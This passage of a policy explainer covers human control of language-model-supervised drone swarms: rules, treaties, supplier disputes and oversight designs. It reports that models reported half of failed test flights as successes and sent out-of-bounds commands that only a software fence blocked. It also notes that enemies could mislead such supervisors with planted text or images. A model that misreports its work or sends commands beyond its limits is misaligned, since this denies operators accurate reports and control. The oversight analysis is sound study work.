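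The depot swarm could skip both reviews under the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but only if it has no autonomous mode. If it had a setting that let it strike unless the operator objected, it would need senior approval even if commanders promised to leave the setting off. Commanders may not modify a weapon to avoid this requirement.

Some weapons that act on their own are also exempt. An operator-supervised system is exempt if it defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against a sudden or very large attack and targets equipment, not people. This exemption might cover a swarm of interceptors that shoots down incoming drones, but it would not cover one that hunts launchers in a valley.

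Even exempt weapons must go through realistic testing, including for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact, which is especially relevant to swarms. Changes made after the initial operational tests need further testing. If a supplier replaced its language model every three months, the army would have to check four new versions a year, and a version that interprets most orders more accurately might still misinterpret "clear the depot" more often.

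The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees about waivers of the directive, including the weapon involved, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Congress can then ask questions, but the notice doesn't prevent the Pentagon from using the weapon.

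The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply its own rules. The directive ties AI in weapons to a wider plan for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Congress's auditors. In February, the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office's staff don't run every weapons test, but the vacancies make it harder to turn general principles into testable requirements.

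### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Public reports do not show whether the Pentagon met that deadline or what the update contains, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The order itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to make the most advanced AI models available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying them. But it also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, and says that commanders remain accountable. The directive must "respect the chain of command", and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to require a person's approval for each strike, or to drop the existing standard of human judgment.

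Annual reviews make sense for such a fast-moving technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy might be outdated within six months. But yearly changes could weaken safeguards with little public debate, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that faster fielding or weaker tests could lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into harming civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that the country would close its bases or airspace to them.

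A language-model supervisor could make that easier if an enemy can feed it misleading text or images. Gallego's letter covers this possibility because he asked about "targeting recommendations" from decision-support software as well as about autonomous weapons. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which co-sponsors the orchestrator contest, has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers to his six questions by 26 June. About a week after writing the letter, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

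Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he expects the military to want weapons that work. That makes the military likely to test the drones' accuracy, but not to test whether operators catch wrong target selections.

If the reports are accurate, a separate change to American targeting doctrine would matter more for the operator's role. Bloomberg reported on internal documents in June 2026. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary by a Russian state outlet, describes a doctrine under which people still initiate actions, with a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the revision followed years of study.

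The current part of that doctrine would allow batch approval, and the future part could move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. But a second-hand summary from a Russian state outlet can't show exactly what the documents permit, and foreseeing such systems doesn't authorise them.

### What Congress has proposed

Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put many of their ideas into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes these provisions as controls within a bill that otherwise encourages the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons and AI.

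The draft would turn the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove them by itself. It would also require that:

- operators can supervise a system, and can intervene or stop it
- a fail-safe lets someone take manual control
- controllers receive enough data to monitor the system
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets
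- the Pentagon keeps a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

None of this would forbid the depot operator from approving 12 targets together. NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't explain what counts as appropriate human judgment. The records would mainly help investigators after a wrong strike.

Manual control is also hard to apply to swarms. The Senate's requirement makes sense for 100 drones only if ordering all of them to hold or return counts as taking control. Otherwise, the requirement would effectively forbid large swarms, which seems unlikely in a bill that supports them.

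One firm prohibition in the draft would bar the military from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban in a separate bill. Another provision would make the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

The House Armed Services Committee's text includes a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to Liang, the section asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but gives it more freedom to decide what to do. The text also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

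The two versions of the bill still had to be merged into one law. On 26 October, Congress was considering safeguards, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026). Four days earlier, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust limits in the bill. The Senate's provisions should therefore be read as proposals that did not yet bind commanders.

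Even if they pass, they will need people to enforce them. The draft gives much of the responsibility for testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds. That could leave very few testers to check whether a swarm meets the legal standard, however strict it is.

### The laws of war and the Red Cross

The laws of war impose duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, whatever technology an army uses. Under Additional Protocol I, these include cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The laws don't mention language models or limit how many targets a person can approve with one click.

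A commander can therefore approve several targets together if the evidence supports attacking each one. At the depot, someone could have checked all 12 videos and then pressed one button. Making the operator press 12 buttons in the same 40 seconds would not have fixed the problem, which was the missing check.

The protocol also contains an older rule that prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. It was written for attacks that hit the whole area, and precise drone strikes on 12 vehicles would probably not break it. But it reflects the principle that a vehicle isn't a lawful target just because it is near one, and that principle applies to batches.

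States that have joined the protocol must also review new weapons for legality before using them. The United States has not joined, but its own directive requires legal reviews. Even if reviewers find that a swarm can be used lawfully, they can't determine whether every future attack will be lawful, because that depends on who is near the target at the time.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended that states add specific rules on autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it recommends limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and allowing their use only where civilians are not present. A human supervisor would also have to be able to intervene in time.

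These proposals would rule out attacks like the one reported near Bakhmut, but probably not the depot system. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and an operator's approval is an intervention. Given the definition's purpose, it would be sensible not to count approval without a real check, but the wording would need to make that explicit. Otherwise, armies could avoid the limits by adding an approval button.

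### Why Geneva has not produced a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats can therefore keep working on a text, but the decision does not commit their governments to binding rules or restrict language-model supervisors.

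The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty that most others want. In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a non-binding United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written for human decisions and doesn't specify how much control people must keep. They worry about gaps in who is responsible, about weapons spreading to armed groups, and about machines deciding whether a person dies. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. Australia did not join them. The United Nations secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had asked states to agree on a treaty by the end of 2026.

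Opponents answer that the laws of war already cover every weapon. The United States has argued that more precise weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and prefers voluntary commitments. It also dislikes the phrase "meaningful human control" because, as Horowitz explains, many existing guided weapons would not meet the level of supervision the phrase implies. Russia has also argued that existing law is enough.

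Competition is another reason. American military leaders have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if their rivals do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In its memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. Neither side wants to give up a weapon first if it expects the other to cheat, and it is hard to tell from inspecting a drone whether its software waits for human approval.

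The opponents are right that killing civilians through carelessness is already unlawful, but that doesn't settle how to prevent it. Existing law would let investigators ask after an attack whether the depot operator could feasibly have checked the videos. A treaty could require a check of every target before the attack, which would give armies a clear standard for deciding how many reviewers they need.

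Drafts in the Geneva talks have concentrated on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty based on that definition might not cover a swarm whose operator approves everything, so it would have to include such swarms explicitly. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto, but the countries with the largest swarms might never sign.

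### Britain and China

British policy sounds stricter than the American directive but leaves similar room for interpretation. The Cove quotes a Ministry of Defence document that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and a wider framework that refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies what an operator must see before approving a target.

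A British commander might approve a batch of aircraft over the sea as targets after seeing good radar tracks, and require a separate check of each vehicle near houses. That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard for outsiders to test, because an army could describe almost any amount of checking as appropriate to the context.

China has supported a ban on what it calls "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In its papers for the Geneva talks, these are weapons that are lethal, operate entirely without human intervention, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects and can evolve by learning on their own. A weapon would need all five features to be banned. The depot swarm would be allowed because an operator approves its targets and can recall the drones. Even a swarm that attacked by itself would be allowed if someone could switch it off.

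That position is a diplomatic proposal, and it doesn't reveal how Chinese units supervise their drones.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

A supplier's terms can matter more when public rules leave so much open. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's technology would be used in the Pentagon's swarm contest only to turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm or have authority over targeting. If the companies kept to those limits, OpenAI's model could not act as the depot supervisor, because it could not draw up the list of 12 targets.

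Limiting OpenAI's model to translation does not reliably keep it out of targeting. The model can turn "clear the depot" into "destroy every vehicle" without having formal authority to choose a target. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to make the model pass on the vague order unchanged or ask the commander what "clear" means. Another company's software could also turn the translated order into a target list.

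OpenAI's broader agreement with the Pentagon, announced the same month, bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the 2023 directive doesn't require a human in the loop, the ban may cover very little. OpenAI has said that later changes to the rules won't loosen its contract, but this doesn't make the existing standard any stricter.

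Google withdrew from the swarm contest, which kept its models out of that project. Its withdrawal did not bind other companies, and the Pentagon can replace Google with another contestant. In 2025, before it withdrew, Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal to use its model, Claude, to translate a commander's intent and coordinate drones. The proposal would not have let Claude make autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and people would have been able to monitor and stop the system. The Pentagon did not choose the proposal.

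By then the two were arguing more broadly about what limits a supplier could set on military use of its models. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth had ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without people, but it did not rule out such weapons forever.

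The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools. It said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose Anthropic wanted to exclude, but didn't want to need a company's permission in the middle of an operation. There is a serious democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's terms of use.

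That argument is weaker when the law sets few rules. "Any lawful use" would include an autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's reviews, and the Pentagon can rewrite the rules for those reviews. Anthropic's limit would have prevented that use of its model until the company agreed, even if the directive allowed it.

In late February the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

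The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the rule on ending contracts as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

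The dispute may matter less for the depot system than its publicity suggests, because Anthropic objected to weapons that act without people, and batch approval keeps a person in the process. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise the first day of American strikes on Iran, which suggests that the military could use the model for targeting without calling the result a fully autonomous weapon. To protect the people in the minibus, a limit would also have to specify what the operator must check before approving the model's list.

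## Which designs keep a person in effective control?

The best-tested safeguards for keeping a person in control are fixed limits that ordinary software enforces, which still work when the operator is tired or out of contact. But a boundary on a map can't distinguish a launcher from a minibus. The operator needs time and evidence to make that distinction, and engineers have tested the designs meant to provide them much less thoroughly.

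### Limits set before launch

Before an armed swarm takes off, its commander could limit its mission to 40 minutes, its area to the land north of a river, and its attacks to at most four strikes, all on rocket launchers. These limits would still apply if jamming cut the link to the swarm and nobody could refuse a strike.

A Swedish test shows how much the software can still decide within such limits. In January 2026, a drone over a test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives, according to InternetUA. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot never had to step in. The test drew wider attention in September, when *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that the drone had relied on a human-drawn map.

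A drone confined to a mapped area still needs a way to choose its target. Scaleout, which developed the software, describes what appears to be the same demonstration in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). In the system it describes, a formula scores every detected object by criteria that people can adjust for each mission. The drone pursues the object with the highest score and can switch to a higher-scoring one in flight without human approval. The people who set the criteria therefore influence the choice of target without seeing any of the objects being scored.

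Limits on area, time and number are easier to enforce than limits on target type, because software can measure them. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, which is precise enough to respect a boundary. It lists the target types as missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. An engineering vehicle is not one of these, though it may have stood in for one on the range. The company can also send new recognition software to a whole swarm without manual work, so what the drones classify as a launcher could change between missions unless someone retests the software.

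The test used one drone, with a pilot ready to take over. Accounts differ on whether the drone had a working connection. The test shows that a drone can finish an attack under limits that people set, but not that those limits would have prevented a wrong strike.

A cap on strikes directly limits the damage, but it also prevents some correct strikes. In the earlier example, the model proposed 39 strikes, 20 on wrong targets and 19 on right ones. If the swarm could attack without approval but had to stop after four strikes, it would hit about two of each. The commander could allow four more after looking at the results. Jamming might prevent the drones from keeping a shared count, so the commander would have to give permission to four particular drones before launch.

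### Holding when nobody answers

A safe default makes the drone hold its position or return if the operator doesn't answer in time, so silence doesn't count as consent.

Ramos Silva and Burke built a version of this into DroneServer. When its information about an aircraft is out of date, the server refuses commands that would start a movement but still accepts orders to land or return. They also set their GPS-guided aircraft to land if the link failed. The operator tested that setting before flying, but the recorded results don't include those tests, so the evidence for it is weak.

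How much jamming disrupts a mission depends on what the drones have to stop doing when they lose contact. If every drone goes home, the enemy can end the search with a jammer. But drones can keep searching without anyone's permission. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, a survey of nearly 38 minutes continued while the program that had started it was disconnected for four minutes, and the aircraft completed every item. Scaleout's system saves detections on board and shares them when a link returns. An armed swarm could save its strike proposals in the same way, so that jamming delays the strikes without stopping the search. Some launchers would still escape, and drones that circle while they wait would use up their batteries.

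### Slowing proposals to the rate a person can review

With paced approval, the software shows the operator a new target only when they have finished with the last one, while the drones keep tracking the others. This removes the growing queue that pushes people into approving targets in batches. At two minutes per review, an operator who spends 70% of their time reviewing can get through 21 proposals an hour, so the 39 proposals in the valley would take nearly two hours.

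The evidence for pacing requests is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, which suggests that fewer requests would help, but the company didn't test a slower pace.

An oversight system also needs a way to choose which proposals wait. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software that ranks attacking drones by threat, for a person who approves or changes the list. Ranking suits air defence, where the attackers won't wait for a review. In the valley, a program might rank a launcher so low that it left before anyone looked at it. The display should at least show how many proposals are waiting and where, and let the operator open any of them.

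Pacing only works if the swarm holds by default. If the drones attack whatever the operator hasn't reached, slower proposals just mean fewer reviews.

### Showing what the model understood

At the depot, the screen could have displayed "clear the depot" as "destroy 12 vehicles: five launchers, six lorries, one minibus" before the model created any strike tasks. The commander would probably have seen the mistake at once.

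*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes a system that builds each task from predefined actions and reports to the operator how it has interpreted the order and what the drones are doing. Predefined actions make the feedback easier to trust, because an action like "survey this area" means the same thing every time.

The best evidence that reviewing the plan helps comes from Ji and colleagues' simulated rescues, where the review prevented most of the failures and took just over a minute. That delay matters little before a search begins, but a launcher that is about to leave could be gone before the review ends.

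The display should be generated from the commands the drones will actually carry out. If the model writes a separate summary, the operator may approve a plan that differs from the one the drones receive. Ramos Silva and Burke similarly argue that the part of the system that tracks the mission should report whether it is finished. But if the software has mistaken a minibus for a lorry, even a display that matches the commands will show "seven lorries", and the commander will have no reason to object.

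### Software that can refuse a plan

Of all these designs, the strongest evidence supports having conventional software reject commands that break the limits, whatever reasons the model gives.

Ramos Silva and Burke ordered 11 model configurations to fly a simulated aircraft to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted area. In 48 of 110 trials the model declined. In the other 62 it sent the command, and DroneServer's fence blocked it every time. When they flew the same mission through another server without such a fence, the aircraft left the area in nine of 30 trials.

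The checks take almost no time, and the models can usually complete a mission even after the server rejects a command. The server rejected at least one command in 27 of the routine trials, and the models still completed 22 of those trials.

The checking software can itself have faults. Testing revealed an error in the altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the fence, and Ramos Silva and Burke fixed the error. The fence also covers only commands that pass through their server, so an army would have to make sure no other program could send orders to the drones.

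Software like this can enforce "stay 500 metres from the school" but not "don't kill civilians", because it cannot measure the second. It could also enforce a procedure, such as rejecting any strike task unless the operator has opened the video of that target. That rule would have blocked the batch approval at the depot. The operator could still open all 12 videos without watching them, but that would take some effort.

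### Cognitive guardrails

A swarm that requires approval for every decision will exhaust its operator, so it needs rules for when approval is required. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) proposes such rules for search and rescue. Cognitive guardrails limit what the swarm may decide by itself, in addition to the usual limits on where it may fly.

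The CAIRN system assigns a probability to each of five search strategies, based on the missing person, the terrain and the weather. When a drone's camera finds a possible clue, a language model judges whether it matters and suggests what to do. CAIRN then updates the probabilities.

Whether the swarm has to ask depends on *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

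Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of strategy *i*. With five strategies, entropy can be at most 2.32. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give two examples, whose entropies are as follows.

| Strategy | One clear favourite | No clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Search the region around the last known position | 65% | 23% |
| Search waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Search trails | 10% | 22% |
| Search shelters | 8% | 21% |
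| Search along contours | 5% | 12% |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 2.29 |

When one strategy is the clear favourite, a drone may follow it or switch to it without asking, but it needs permission to switch to any other. When there is no clear favourite, the drone may switch between the four leading strategies as long as it notifies the operator, but it still needs permission for a contour search.

Suppose the region search is the clear favourite among CAIRN's five strategies when a drone spots a missing girl's red hat by a lake. CAIRN treats the hat as a strong clue, multiplies the probability of the waterways strategy by 1.8 and rescales all five probabilities to total 100%. Waterways rises from 12% to about 20%, but the region search falls only to 59%, so the swarm needs the operator's approval before it moves to the lake. In a similar simulated search with seven drones, the operator approved the change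 and a drone found the girl on the shore.

Three other guardrails apply at the same time. A drone may make a small detour without approval, such as spending two minutes inspecting a red object in a tree. Larger detours are queued for review by a person or the swarm's planning software. Separate language-model "advocates" check the plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems, and refer it to the operator if their assessments can't be reconciled. Hard limits on altitude, range, area and battery apply regardless of the models' output.

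The entropy rule would be dangerous if an army copied it for strikes. CAIRN gives the drones more freedom when its uncertainty about the best strategy is highest, which is sensible in a search because a wrong choice wastes only some time. If targeting software gives a vehicle a 51% chance of being a launcher and a 49% chance of being a farm lorry, that uncertainty is a reason to ask a person, or not to strike at all. The cost-benefit rule has a similar problem, because nobody can weigh civilian lives against two minutes of battery.

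The guardrails also depend on the language model's judgment of each clue. Cleland-Huang and colleagues asked a model twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist with a red one, and it answered yes once and no once. If the model wrongly dismisses a clue, the swarm may never refer it to the operator.

Asking the operator was also slow. Each of the model's five steps took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o, so a question might take about two and a half to four minutes to reach the operator. A lost child can usually wait that long, but a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour would travel at least 2.5 kilometres in that time. A newer model might be faster. The researchers tested CAIRN only in simulations, set many of the numbers by their own judgment, and left comparisons with ordinary search methods to later work.

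### Records that the model can't edit

The record of an attack can show that operators are approving strikes without looking. Although this comes too late for anyone harmed in that attack, it can come in time to protect people in the next one.

Ramos Silva and Burke judged every flight from evidence the model couldn't alter, including a separate recorder, the server's log and the captured radio messages. They found that models had reported half of the failed flights as successes. The capture files come to about 46 gigabytes for roughly a thousand flights, or less than 50 megabytes each. They therefore need little storage, although video from 100 drones would need much more.

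A swarm's record should also show how long each target stayed on the operator's screen and which targets the operator rejected. Data from attack drones is especially hard to preserve because the explosion usually destroys their memory. They would have to send their data before exploding, but jamming may block the transmission, and transmitting may reveal their position.

### Measuring whether oversight works

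An army could use exercises and these records to test whether an operator really controls a swarm. It could learn most of what matters from four measures.

| Measure | Measured so far | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | 13.6% by Anthropic's testers, in coding | Trained operators of an armed swarm |
| Time per decision | An extra 76 seconds to review a simulated rescue plan | Strike reviews at the busiest moments |
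| How often a rejection changes the outcome | Plan review improved simulated rescues, but nobody counted rejections separately | Whether the swarm leaves a rejected target alone |
| Time to stop the swarm | Model response times, and a radio kill switch on two single aircraft | A whole armed swarm, with and without jamming |

Planted errors are the most direct test of effective control. During an exercise, trainers add wrong targets to the proposals and count how many the operator rejects. They also have to count the correct proposals the operator rejects, because someone who refuses everything will catch every error. The errors must be rare, or the operator will be unusually alert.

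A short exercise won't measure precisely how often operators catch errors. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. An army would need to combine results from many operators and include the last hours of long shifts.

Time per decision is easy to record but can be misleading. The average can be long even if an operator had only five seconds per target during the ten minutes when a convoy appeared. Operators may also be slow without being careful, so the figure is of little use without the share of errors they caught.

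The army could check whether rejections matter by counting how many rejected targets the swarm attacks later in the same mission. If an operator rejects ten targets and another drone strikes three of them after a new proposal, the rejections changed the outcome in only seven cases.

The time to stop runs from the operator's command until the last drone has broken off, because one slow drone can kill someone even if the other 99 stop within a second. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that emergency stops should bypass the language model because it is too slow. Cutting the motors through the model takes two responses, or about six seconds with the slowest model. A drone flying at 20 metres a second could cover about 120 metres in that time. Their safety pilot used a radio switch that acted directly on the autopilot.

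### What if the enemy has no such limits?

Commanders may object that an enemy whose drones never wait for permission will strike first. Such drones are also harder to stop with jamming, and Scaleout calls autonomy "a prerequisite for mission success" where communications are poor. If a swarm waits for permission while an enemy launcher drives away, that launcher may kill soldiers on the swarm's side an hour later.

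But most of these designs give the enemy very little advantage. Plan checks take a fraction of a millisecond, records mainly take up storage, and limits set before launch need no radio link. Only careful review and holding when the link fails cause serious delay. A swarm can also attack with a person still authorising the weapons. In an American live-fire test, one operator set the mission and authorised the weapons while software handled the flying and final guidance, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. That is the company's account of its own product, and the operator may have authorised the weapons without looking at each target.

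Unreviewed strikes also waste drones, since about half of the strikes proposed in the valley example were aimed at the wrong targets.

The objection is strongest for air defence, where even a 30-second review may be too long. A commander there can reasonably let interceptors fire without review within a small area for a few minutes, with someone ready to stop them. This is much harder to justify over a town, because skipping the review removes the time in which someone could notice a civilian vehicle.
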